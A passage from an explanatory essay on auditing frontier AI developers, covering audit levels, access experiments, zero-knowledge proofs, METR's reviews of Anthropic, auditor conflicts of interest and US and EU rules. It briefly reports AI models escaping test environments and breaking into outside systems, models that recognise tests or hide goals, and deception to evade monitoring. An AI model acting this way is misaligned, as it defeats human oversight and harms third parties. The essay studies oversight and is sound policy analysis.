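At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In the hospital's case, the auditor might test the model the company supplied and read the company's summary of its own tests. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and assess risks across the whole company. They might choose which raw transcripts to read and ask who could have delayed the release. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term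 goal for the leading companies.

The third level relies on fewer assumptions and more direct checks than the second. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. For the hospital's supplier, this would include ruling out forged transcripts and a copy of the model altered to behave well during the audit. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so the proposal calls for research and trials to make such audits possible. Until then, every audit of an AI company rests partly on the assumption that the company isn't lying in some elaborate way, which is usually reasonable, but the hospital should know that it is making this assumption.

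The proposal covers a lot more, including the kinds of access auditors would need (to the inside of the model, training records, the allocation of computing, governance records and staff) and ways to protect secrets, such as letting only a few auditors read certain documents on the company's premises. Its weakest point is probably one that it acknowledges. An audit needs a meaningful standard to audit against, and the industry hardly has any. Some of the people behind the proposal also work for organisations that would do the auditing, though that is hard to avoid in such a small field. (Who should choose and pay the auditors is a separate problem.)

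### How much access is enough?

Companies resist giving auditors deep access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. To measure how much difference access makes, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the number of questions the auditor could ask, the size of its network (a stand-in for computing power), and how much of the model it could see. The most restricted auditor saw only the model's answer. Others also saw the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the model's internal calculations, added one layer at a time starting from the layers nearest the answer.

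In the first task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. The experiment used 1,650 small models, and the auditor could ask between 4 and 100 questions for each estimate. More questions and more computing power improved the estimates more than looking deeper inside the models did.

The second task was about cheating. The auditor asked the model a question, and the developer reported either the model's real response or its response to a different input. Access was decisive, and the earliest layers helped most. This makes sense because a developer can easily swap the final answer, while the earliest layers still carry much information about the actual input.

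The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Seeing one of a model's internal layers helped the auditor a lot, but seeing more layers added little. Asking more questions and using more computation helped modestly. On kinds of lies the auditor had not been trained on, deeper access sometimes didn't help, but more computation still did.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that these resources are partly interchangeable, so an auditor who can't inspect the model's internals might negotiate for more questions or more computing power instead. This probably works if the hospital wants to know, for example, whether the model makes more mistakes about women's records than men's, but it is a poor trade if the worry is that the company will cheat.

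The results are only a rough guide to real audits. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and a better auditing method might have done more with the same access. None of the tasks involved searching for dangerous abilities. The auditors also couldn't read the company's documents or interview its staff, which is most of what an auditor would do to check its processes and practices.

### Proving a result without showing the model

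A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove some claims about its model while keeping the model secret, which would make access less contentious. This is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and brings them out. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be guessing, and your chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. So after 20 right answers he can be confident that the balls are different, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

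A company can prove to an auditor that a particular AI model scored at least, say, 95% on a test without revealing the numbers that make up the model. The company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes every one of those numbers without revealing any of them. The auditor then supplies the test questions, and the company runs the committed model on them. The company's software encodes the model's long series of simple calculations as a record in which a mistake at any step would spoil a large part of the rest. The company commits to this record before the auditor chooses which places in it to check. If a false step would spoil half of the record, 20 random checks would all miss the damage less than once in a million times. The software also mixes random numbers into the record so that the places the auditor sees reveal nothing about the model.

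A company could use the same method to show that it complied with a rule, as long as somebody can write the rule as a calculation. Much of what the hospital wants to know can't be written that way. A zero-knowledge proof can't show that twelve biologists spent 600 hours on anything, or that the safety team would get its way in an argument. A company could also prove that it did a calculation correctly using invented records, and the result would still be false.

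Somebody also has to judge whether the test was any good, and the hospital has to trust that the committed model is the one answering its doctors. The company could prove which model gave each answer, but for a large model each proof takes far more computing than the answer itself. A developer could also prove that it trained one model within an agreed limit on computing, but not that it isn't training another in a different data centre. Somebody would have to count the developer's chips to check for that.

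Finally, the auditor has to trust the cryptography and the software. A programming error could let a false proof through, and in some versions the people who set up the system could keep a secret that lets them forge proofs. These risks are easier to manage than the risk that a company is lying, because many independent experts can examine the software without seeing the model.

### METR's October review

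Most checks of AI companies still depend on people reading documents and asking questions. In October 2025, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed an early Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

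A year later METR reviewed a much longer document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued among other things that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

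Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident the methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

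The reviewers endorsed Anthropic's conclusion but not most of its argument. A hospital that read only a headline saying that an independent evaluator agreed the risk was low would not learn this. Nor would it learn that the agreement could quickly go out of date, because models become more capable with every release.

### METR's November assessment

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The first big result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

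This was a far bigger exercise than the October review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for models Anthropic had not released and the dates when most Anthropic staff could start using them. This access matters because a developer can already be using an unreleased model to help build its successor while outsiders are still studying the previous one.

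Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement, an index that combines many tests, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

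The interviews alone would have made progress look much faster. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They may have been right about their own tasks, but a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run. An auditor who relied only on interviews would have learned very little about how fast the models were improving.

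The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private views. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the company's private central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, and that, according to the private report, the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would have been unlikely to guess that the company was so close to a doubling. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

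METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what was holding research back. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. OpenAI's broken promise raised a similar question in 2023, and outsiders still can't answer it for either company.

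Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Its leaders say they want the industry to slow down, and publishing ways to speed up research would do the opposite. But the same details are commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have wanted to keep them from rivals anyway, and readers can't tell whether a redaction also spared it embarrassment. METR had some protection against this because it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the evidence it couldn't discuss.

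A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Brundage and colleagues suggest that when the public gets a redacted audit, boards and in some cases regulators should get the full one. A parliamentary committee is not a regulator, but the refusal suggests that companies won't readily agree to this unless a law requires it.

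Deep access and public evidence don't always go together. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that summer and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Yet in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks that a careful reader of the resulting report can interpret it about as well as the investigators could. In November METR saw far more, but readers have to take much more of it on METR's word. The hospital then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR isn't selling the model.

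Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts to find the cases it disclosed in July, in which its models broke into real computer systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was gathering transcripts for METR in August when it found some that the search had missed, including one of a fourth break-in. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had every reason to get the first search right, but it found the gap only because of an outsider's request.

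### Claims that nobody can check yet

Even an auditor with complete access can examine only what has already happened. It can check whether a company delayed its last model, but not whether the company will keep a promise to delay the next one when a rival is a month ahead. At best, it can examine what would make the promise hard to break, such as who has the authority to break it and what they would lose. Predictions of low risk also depend on what happens later. The October reviewers relied mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and in November their colleagues estimated that those abilities were growing about twice as fast as before. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit state its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them fails. Under that rule, an audit that relied on the models' limited abilities might expire very soon.

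The auditor could report how often the model refused the pathogen requests and how large the sample was, but some of a model's most important properties have no accepted measure. In its August report, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, the way it trained these ones and its own tests of their behaviour. Each is some evidence, but nobody has a method for combining them into a probability, so two competent auditors could read the same files and disagree about whether "very unlikely" is justified. The report also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and failing to find a hidden goal doesn't show that there isn't one.

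Cotra concludes that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI. The claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that kind of test. Cotra would rather outsiders worked like scientists, inventing ways to find out how dangerous the models are and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safeguards that work, and independent researchers could notice when an evaluator had been too lenient.

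This seems right about misalignment, but it is a weaker objection to auditing the rest. An auditor could determine this year whether the company ran the tests it described, and whether it ran them on the model it sells. The hospital has reason to insist on an answer, but the woman in the distant town would be mistaken to treat a good answer as proof that the model is safe.

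## Who checks the auditors?

A hospital that relies on an audit of its AI supplier has to trust the auditor. The auditor might lack the skill to find a problem, or find one and leave it out of the report. So the hospital should ask the same questions about the auditor as it asked about the company: what the auditor would lose by being wrong, whether its earlier reports proved accurate, and whether anyone else can check its work.

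Somebody would have to check the second auditor too, and this could go on forever, but each check can be much smaller than the last. A second auditor can sample the first one's findings, just as the first sampled the company's test sessions. If the first auditor invented ten findings out of 100, repeating ten chosen at random would catch at least one of them about two times in three, with a tenth of the work. This works only if the second auditor is independent of both the first auditor and the company.

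### When the company picks its auditor

Companies usually choose their own auditors, pay them, and decide whether to hire them again. An auditor may lose a client by writing a harsh report but will probably keep the client by writing a lenient one, and perhaps nobody will ever find out that it was lenient.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 2 a year from each client. With a discount factor of 0.9, each client's future business is worth 18. The auditor finds a problem at one client and thinks there is a 50% chance that the client will leave if the report mentions it, so reporting the problem costs 9 on average. If the auditor hides the problem and is exposed, it loses all its clients. With ten clients it would lose 180, so reporting is more profitable if the chance of exposure is above 5%. With three clients it would lose 54, and the chance has to be above about 17%. With one client, the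 chance has to be above 50%.

This is a problem for AI auditing because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but an AI auditor that upsets one frontier developer might lose a third of its income.

Having many clients doesn't guarantee honesty either. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five biggest accounting firms when it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that was hiding large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. That was well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to be strict. But the partners who handled Enron's account had built their careers on it. They stood to lose a great deal personally if Enron left, while all of Andersen's partners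 would share the damage to its name from a bad audit.

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which advised on several of the new AI audit laws, uses Andersen's collapse to show how much an auditor has at stake, since one fraud can destroy it. This is true, but Andersen had just as much at stake before Enron failed, and it still signed Enron's accounts.

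Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose which agencies would rate them, paid for the ratings, and could take the next deal to a rival. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Yet the big agencies survived. They had all made much the same mistake, so investors had no obviously better agency to turn to, and many investors' rules required a rating from one of them.

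Reputation is best at keeping auditors strict when a company buys an audit to convince someone. A careful developer that wants to sell to a hospital gains little from an auditor the hospital considers lenient, so it has reason to hire a strict one. Once the law requires every developer to have an audit, careless developers need one too, and they will look for the auditor most likely to pass them. Compulsory audits therefore need stronger protection against conflicts of interest than voluntary ones.

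Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, but Anthropic still chose METR and decided how much it could see. An evaluator whose work depends on access has some reason to avoid offending the company that grants it, even if its staff try hard to ignore that reason.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

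The existing system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did.

These figures mean that a clean report was almost worthless. Out of 100 plants, 93 would get a clean report, but only 41 would be within the limit. Even if the other 7 plants were all over the limit, as reported, a clean report would raise the chance that a plant was within the limit only from 41% to 44%.

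The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for new rules and left the rest under the old system. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants pick them, and auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant. Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

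Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. If false reports about particles fell by that much, a report that a plant was within the limit would have been correct about 80% of the time, instead of 44%. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs most. Presumably, it had been cheaper for them to get a passing report than to reduce pollution, until the new rules made passing reports harder to get.

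Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period, and they were more truthful at the plants with the new rules. So the regulator could get more truthful reports from the same auditors by changing a system that, in effect, paid them to lie.

Each plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each measure contributed. A government that copied only the cheapest of the three might get much less of the benefit.

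### What could AI regulators copy?

Central payment would be the easiest to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public agency could pay auditors a fixed fee from it. Governments already collect money from AI developers in a similar way. Illinois's new AI law, for example, charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering it.

Random assignment is harder because so few people can do the work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns developers that qualified auditors will be scarce at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may have no auditing experience or may be too close to the companies. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer and one has a conflict of interest, a random draw doesn't add much. The agency could still choose the auditor itself,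 which would remove the auditor's reason to please the company. It could also rotate auditors every few years, so that each expects somebody else to check its work.

Repeat checks would probably be the most valuable. A regulator can repeat a random part of every audit, since there are too few developers for it to repeat only one audit in ten. A second team could rerun some of the tests for dangerous abilities on the same version of the model, or read a few of the transcripts that the first team said it had read. The developer would have to keep the old model and records made at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, draws the same lesson from accounting and argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification.

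AI audits are also harder to recheck than measurements of chimney smoke. A second smoke measurement should roughly match the first, so a large gap looks suspicious. But two competent AI auditors can honestly disagree about the same evidence, and good tests remain notoriously hard to build, according to the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). So repeat checks and bonuses for accuracy would work much better for claims such as "the model refused 98% of these requests" than for claims such as "the risk is low".

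In Gujarat, the false readings were detectable because they clustered just under the limit. Regulators could also easily check for this pattern in AI test scores. If frontier models kept scoring just below the level at which a company would have to add safeguards, a regulator should investigate.

### Paying auditors to be vigilant

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both eyes open* that motivating auditors by paying them for each violation they find could backfire badly. They model a market of government-licensed private regulators using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy strategies that have done well. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods. AI companies see that choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely.

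Suppose good methods cost a regulator 1 for each company it oversees, and that companies behave safely only if their regulator has them. The government offers a bounty of 2 for every unsafe company a regulator catches. A regulator with good methods deters its companies from unsafe behavior, so it catches nobody and loses 1 per company, while a regulator without them also catches nobody but spends nothing. Regulators therefore choose not to pay for good methods, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely.

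Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A good regulator now earns 2 and spends 1, while a bad one earns nothing, as long as the government always discovers its failures.

That last condition matters a lot, because if the government discovers only a share d of failures, a bad regulator expects to keep (1 − d) of its payment R. It does better to be good only when R − 1 > (1 − d)R, which means dR > 1. A payment of 2 is enough if the government discovers more than half of the failures. If it discovers one in ten, the payment has to be more than 10. The paper therefore stresses that governments still need to be able to monitor the industry well themselves. It also warns against making payments too generous, except where AI could do great harm to outsiders, because strict regulators will sometimes slow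 down companies whose systems are fairly safe.

In the model, companies are matched with a regulator and don't shop around for a lenient one, so it leaves out the problem in Gujarat. A good payment rule would help less if the company could hire someone else.

### The law in December 2026

American legislators have started writing rules for AI auditors but have mostly kept the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. In this table, "IVO" stands for independent verification organisation, a private body that a government approves to assess AI developers or systems.

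| Law or bill | Status | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who approves auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026, audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026, voluntary | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer may pay market rates | State agency designates IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026, registry by 2029 | No new rule | No new rule | Auditors must register with the state |
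| Connecticut pilot | Enacted spring 2026 | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | State may approve up to five IVOs |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study under way | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits | Bill in Congress | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | Bill in Congress | Developer | Bill doesn't say | US Department of Commerce |

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. These rules stop a developer from openly paying for a favorable report, but it can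 still decline to rehire an auditor who writes an unfavorable one. The audit clause also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law, including whether it followed its own published safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass easily. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may stop it from taking notes or removing copies. The developer redacts trade secrets and anything that might endanger security, then publishes the report. Even the state's attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy.

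California, by contrast, created a system of approved auditors, called IVOs, without requiring anyone to use them. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating IVOs by January 2028. An IVO must not depend on the company it assesses or let its fee depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary.

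Earlier drafts would have given developers much more reason to take part. In one version (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This seems a clear improvement, because a developer that could choose who issued a certificate worth millions in court would be strongly tempted to find a lenient issuer.

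The other California law mainly requires auditors to register, rather than testing their skill. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the final law does not mention this. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer soon after auditing it still has a reason to be lenient.

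Connecticut's pilot falls between these approaches, because certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend how to license auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. So under these state laws, no developer has to be audited before 2028.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious proposal is a federal bill, H.R. 9925, known as the FRONTIER Act. Its main sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* dates the bill's introduction to 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before a House committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

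The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large frontier developers to have a yearly compliance audit, on nearly the same terms as in Illinois. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety framework is good enough, as well as whether the company follows it, which would close the gap in the Illinois law for these companies.

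The bill has several good protections for the IVO's independence. The IVO would report at least every six months, and the government would get the report when the company does, which leaves the company little chance to bargain over the wording. Officials could see the unredacted version and order an extra assessment to check the findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

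The rules on losing a licence resemble the payments that Bova and colleagues recommend. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a suitable fix that the developer ignored. This would give an IVO a strong reason to document the weaknesses it finds.

But a government may hesitate to use this power when there are few IVOs, because the largest developers would then have nobody to assess them. After Andersen collapsed, US prosecutors let KPMG, another of the biggest accounting firms, avoid a trial in 2005 when it admitted selling illegal tax shelters and paid $456 million. Many people attributed this leniency to fear of losing a second big firm. The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful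 misconduct. A small auditor might refuse the work without this protection, because one disaster could bankrupt it, but the protection also means that an IVO that was careless, without wilful misconduct, would risk little more than its licence.

The bill would let developers choose their IVOs, and it doesn't say who would pay them. It requires the Department of Commerce to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and it requires a yearly report on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. These are sensible steps, but Congress already knows about the most obvious threat to that independence and could remove it now.

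The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements, and names the Illinois law as a target. Congress could therefore replace the first compulsory state audits before any have taken place. OpenAI supports the bill, and a company can have good reasons to prefer one national rule to many state ones. This one is also stricter than Illinois's in important ways. But OpenAI would be one of the few companies entitled to choose its own IVO, so its support is weak evidence that the system would be tough.

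### Should private verifiers compete?

The idea behind IVOs is that private organisations can oversee AI better than a government agency could. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls her version "regulatory markets". A government sets the results it wants, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and licenses private regulators that compete to find ways of achieving those results. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has proposed a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit that turned his proposal into model legislation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers without requiring them all to use the same testing method.

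This has advantages. Officials generally know less about AI than the companies do, and a test that Congress wrote into law in 2026 could be useless by 2028. Policy Gradients, which also supports the bill, values the bill's ability to adapt as models and safety methods change. A specialist verifier could improve its tests every month and might pay well enough to hire people who would otherwise work for the developers. In the model by Bova and colleagues, when nobody is sure how dangerous AI is, a well-designed market also balances safety against needless delay better than direct government regulation does.

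AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes compulsory insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. The essay is out of date in saying that SB 813 failed, because California enacted an amended version in September. The objection still applies, because the final law lets developers choose and pay their IVOs.

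The objection seems right, but the problem is who hires the verifiers, not competition itself. Verifiers try to please whoever hires them. If developers hire them, a verifier can win business by being cheap, quick and forgiving, and competition could ruin the tests. If a public agency hires them, a verifier can win business by finding problems that its rivals missed, and competition could improve the tests.

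Supporters can reply that verifiers who please developers too much will lose their licences, but this threat only deters them if the government notices bad work, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal it. Suppose a verifier approves a developer so careless that it has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. There is still an 82% chance that it will cause none in ten years, which would leave the verifier's record looking perfect. The government would have to check the verifier's work directly by repeating some of its audits. This takes expertise that governments are said to lack, but much less of it than doing every audit themselves.

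The people who design these systems have interests too. Miles Brundage, first author on the proposal for frontier audits, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote them. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million. Its funders included Fathom and a company that insures AI products, along with current and former employees of frontier developers. Fathom wants governments to adopt its IVO model, the insurer could use audits to set its prices, and the employees may own shares in companies that AVERI wants others to audit. Nothing suggests that this money has bought AVERI's opinions, but AVERI should publish who funds it and how much each gives, as it would presumably expect an auditor to do.

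Congress could keep competing private verifiers and still avoid most of the conflict of interest. The Department of Commerce could license several IVOs, assign one to each developer, and pay it from a levy on the industry. A second IVO would repeat a random part of the work. The few developers covered by the bill could easily afford this. They would lose the right to choose their examiner, but a company that expects to pass should not mind that much.

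## Can liability, regulation and insurance correct a developer's incentives?

If an auditor discovers that a developer skipped a safeguard, the developer has little reason to change unless it loses something as a result. Few customers may leave when the safeguard protects people other than them. Courts, regulators and insurers can still make the developer pay through damages, fines or higher premiums.

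Let F now stand for a fine instead of the value of future business, and let q be the chance that the developer has to pay it. The developer keeps the safeguard when

g ≤ pδV/(1 − δ) + qF.

For the patient developer with a 1% chance of losing its customers, the first term was 0.9. If it also faces a 10% chance of a fine of 50, the limit rises to 5.9, so it would keep a safeguard that costs 5. A developer that counted strangers' losses at a twentieth of its own had the same limit without any fine. A fine can therefore make an indifferent company act like a caring one, and the hospital doesn't have to guess which kind it has.

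The fine has to come quickly, though. A fine of 50 paid after five years in court is equivalent to a fine today of about 30 for the patient developer (δ = 0.9) but less than 2 for the impatient one (δ = 0.5). A delayed fine therefore has the least effect on impatient companies, which most need deterring.

### Lawsuits

Civil liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, is the only mechanism here in which F grows automatically with the damage. It also covers people who never bought anything from the developer. If an attacker uses the model to shut down the town's water supply, the woman who lives there can at least try to sue the developer.

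She would probably struggle to win. She would have to show that the attacker used this model, that the developer was careless, and that proper testing would have prevented the attack. The developer holds most of the evidence, and its lawyers would blame the attacker. If victims win only one case in five, the developer expects to pay for a fifth of the harm it causes. A court could correct for this by awarding five times the damage, but American courts keep such punitive awards for especially bad conduct.

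Lawmakers can raise q by making cases easier to prove. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover products put on sale after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

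The hospital can write its own liability rules into a contract. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses without a maximum. The hospital should ask which losses its supplier's indemnity covers, since one limited to copyright claims would not cover harm caused by the model reporting a drug allergy that the patient doesn't have.

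### Fines in California and Europe

A regulator can fine a developer before anyone gets hurt, and doesn't need a victim to prove a case. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, takes this approach. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

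SB 53 gives published safety promises some legal force by making it illegal for a developer to violate its own framework. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. But a developer can still drop a promise by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or $1 million about every eight minutes. Even if the state caught every violation, a single fine would not deter a developer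 that saved $2 million by skipping a test. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might find many in one episode, but the maximum fines for a hundred violations would still equal only about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue.

The lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the fine. A public finding that the company lied about its testing would reach every customer at once, which raises p. How much that matters again depends on whether customers care about the lie.

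The legislature also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident mostly to events that cause actual harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A false tip that lands in a police spam folder almost certainly doesn't count. Developers therefore don't have to report most near misses, even though regulators could learn a great deal from them about what might go wrong next.

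Europe's fines are much bigger. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must run tests that include simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which would often cost a large company more than the fine.

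If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter matches the third, its revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion and the largest possible European fine will be about $1.5 billion. The table compares that fine with the Californian penalty and with the $1.5 billion that Sellers reports Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case.

| Payment | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to earn it at its third-quarter rate |
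|---|---|---|
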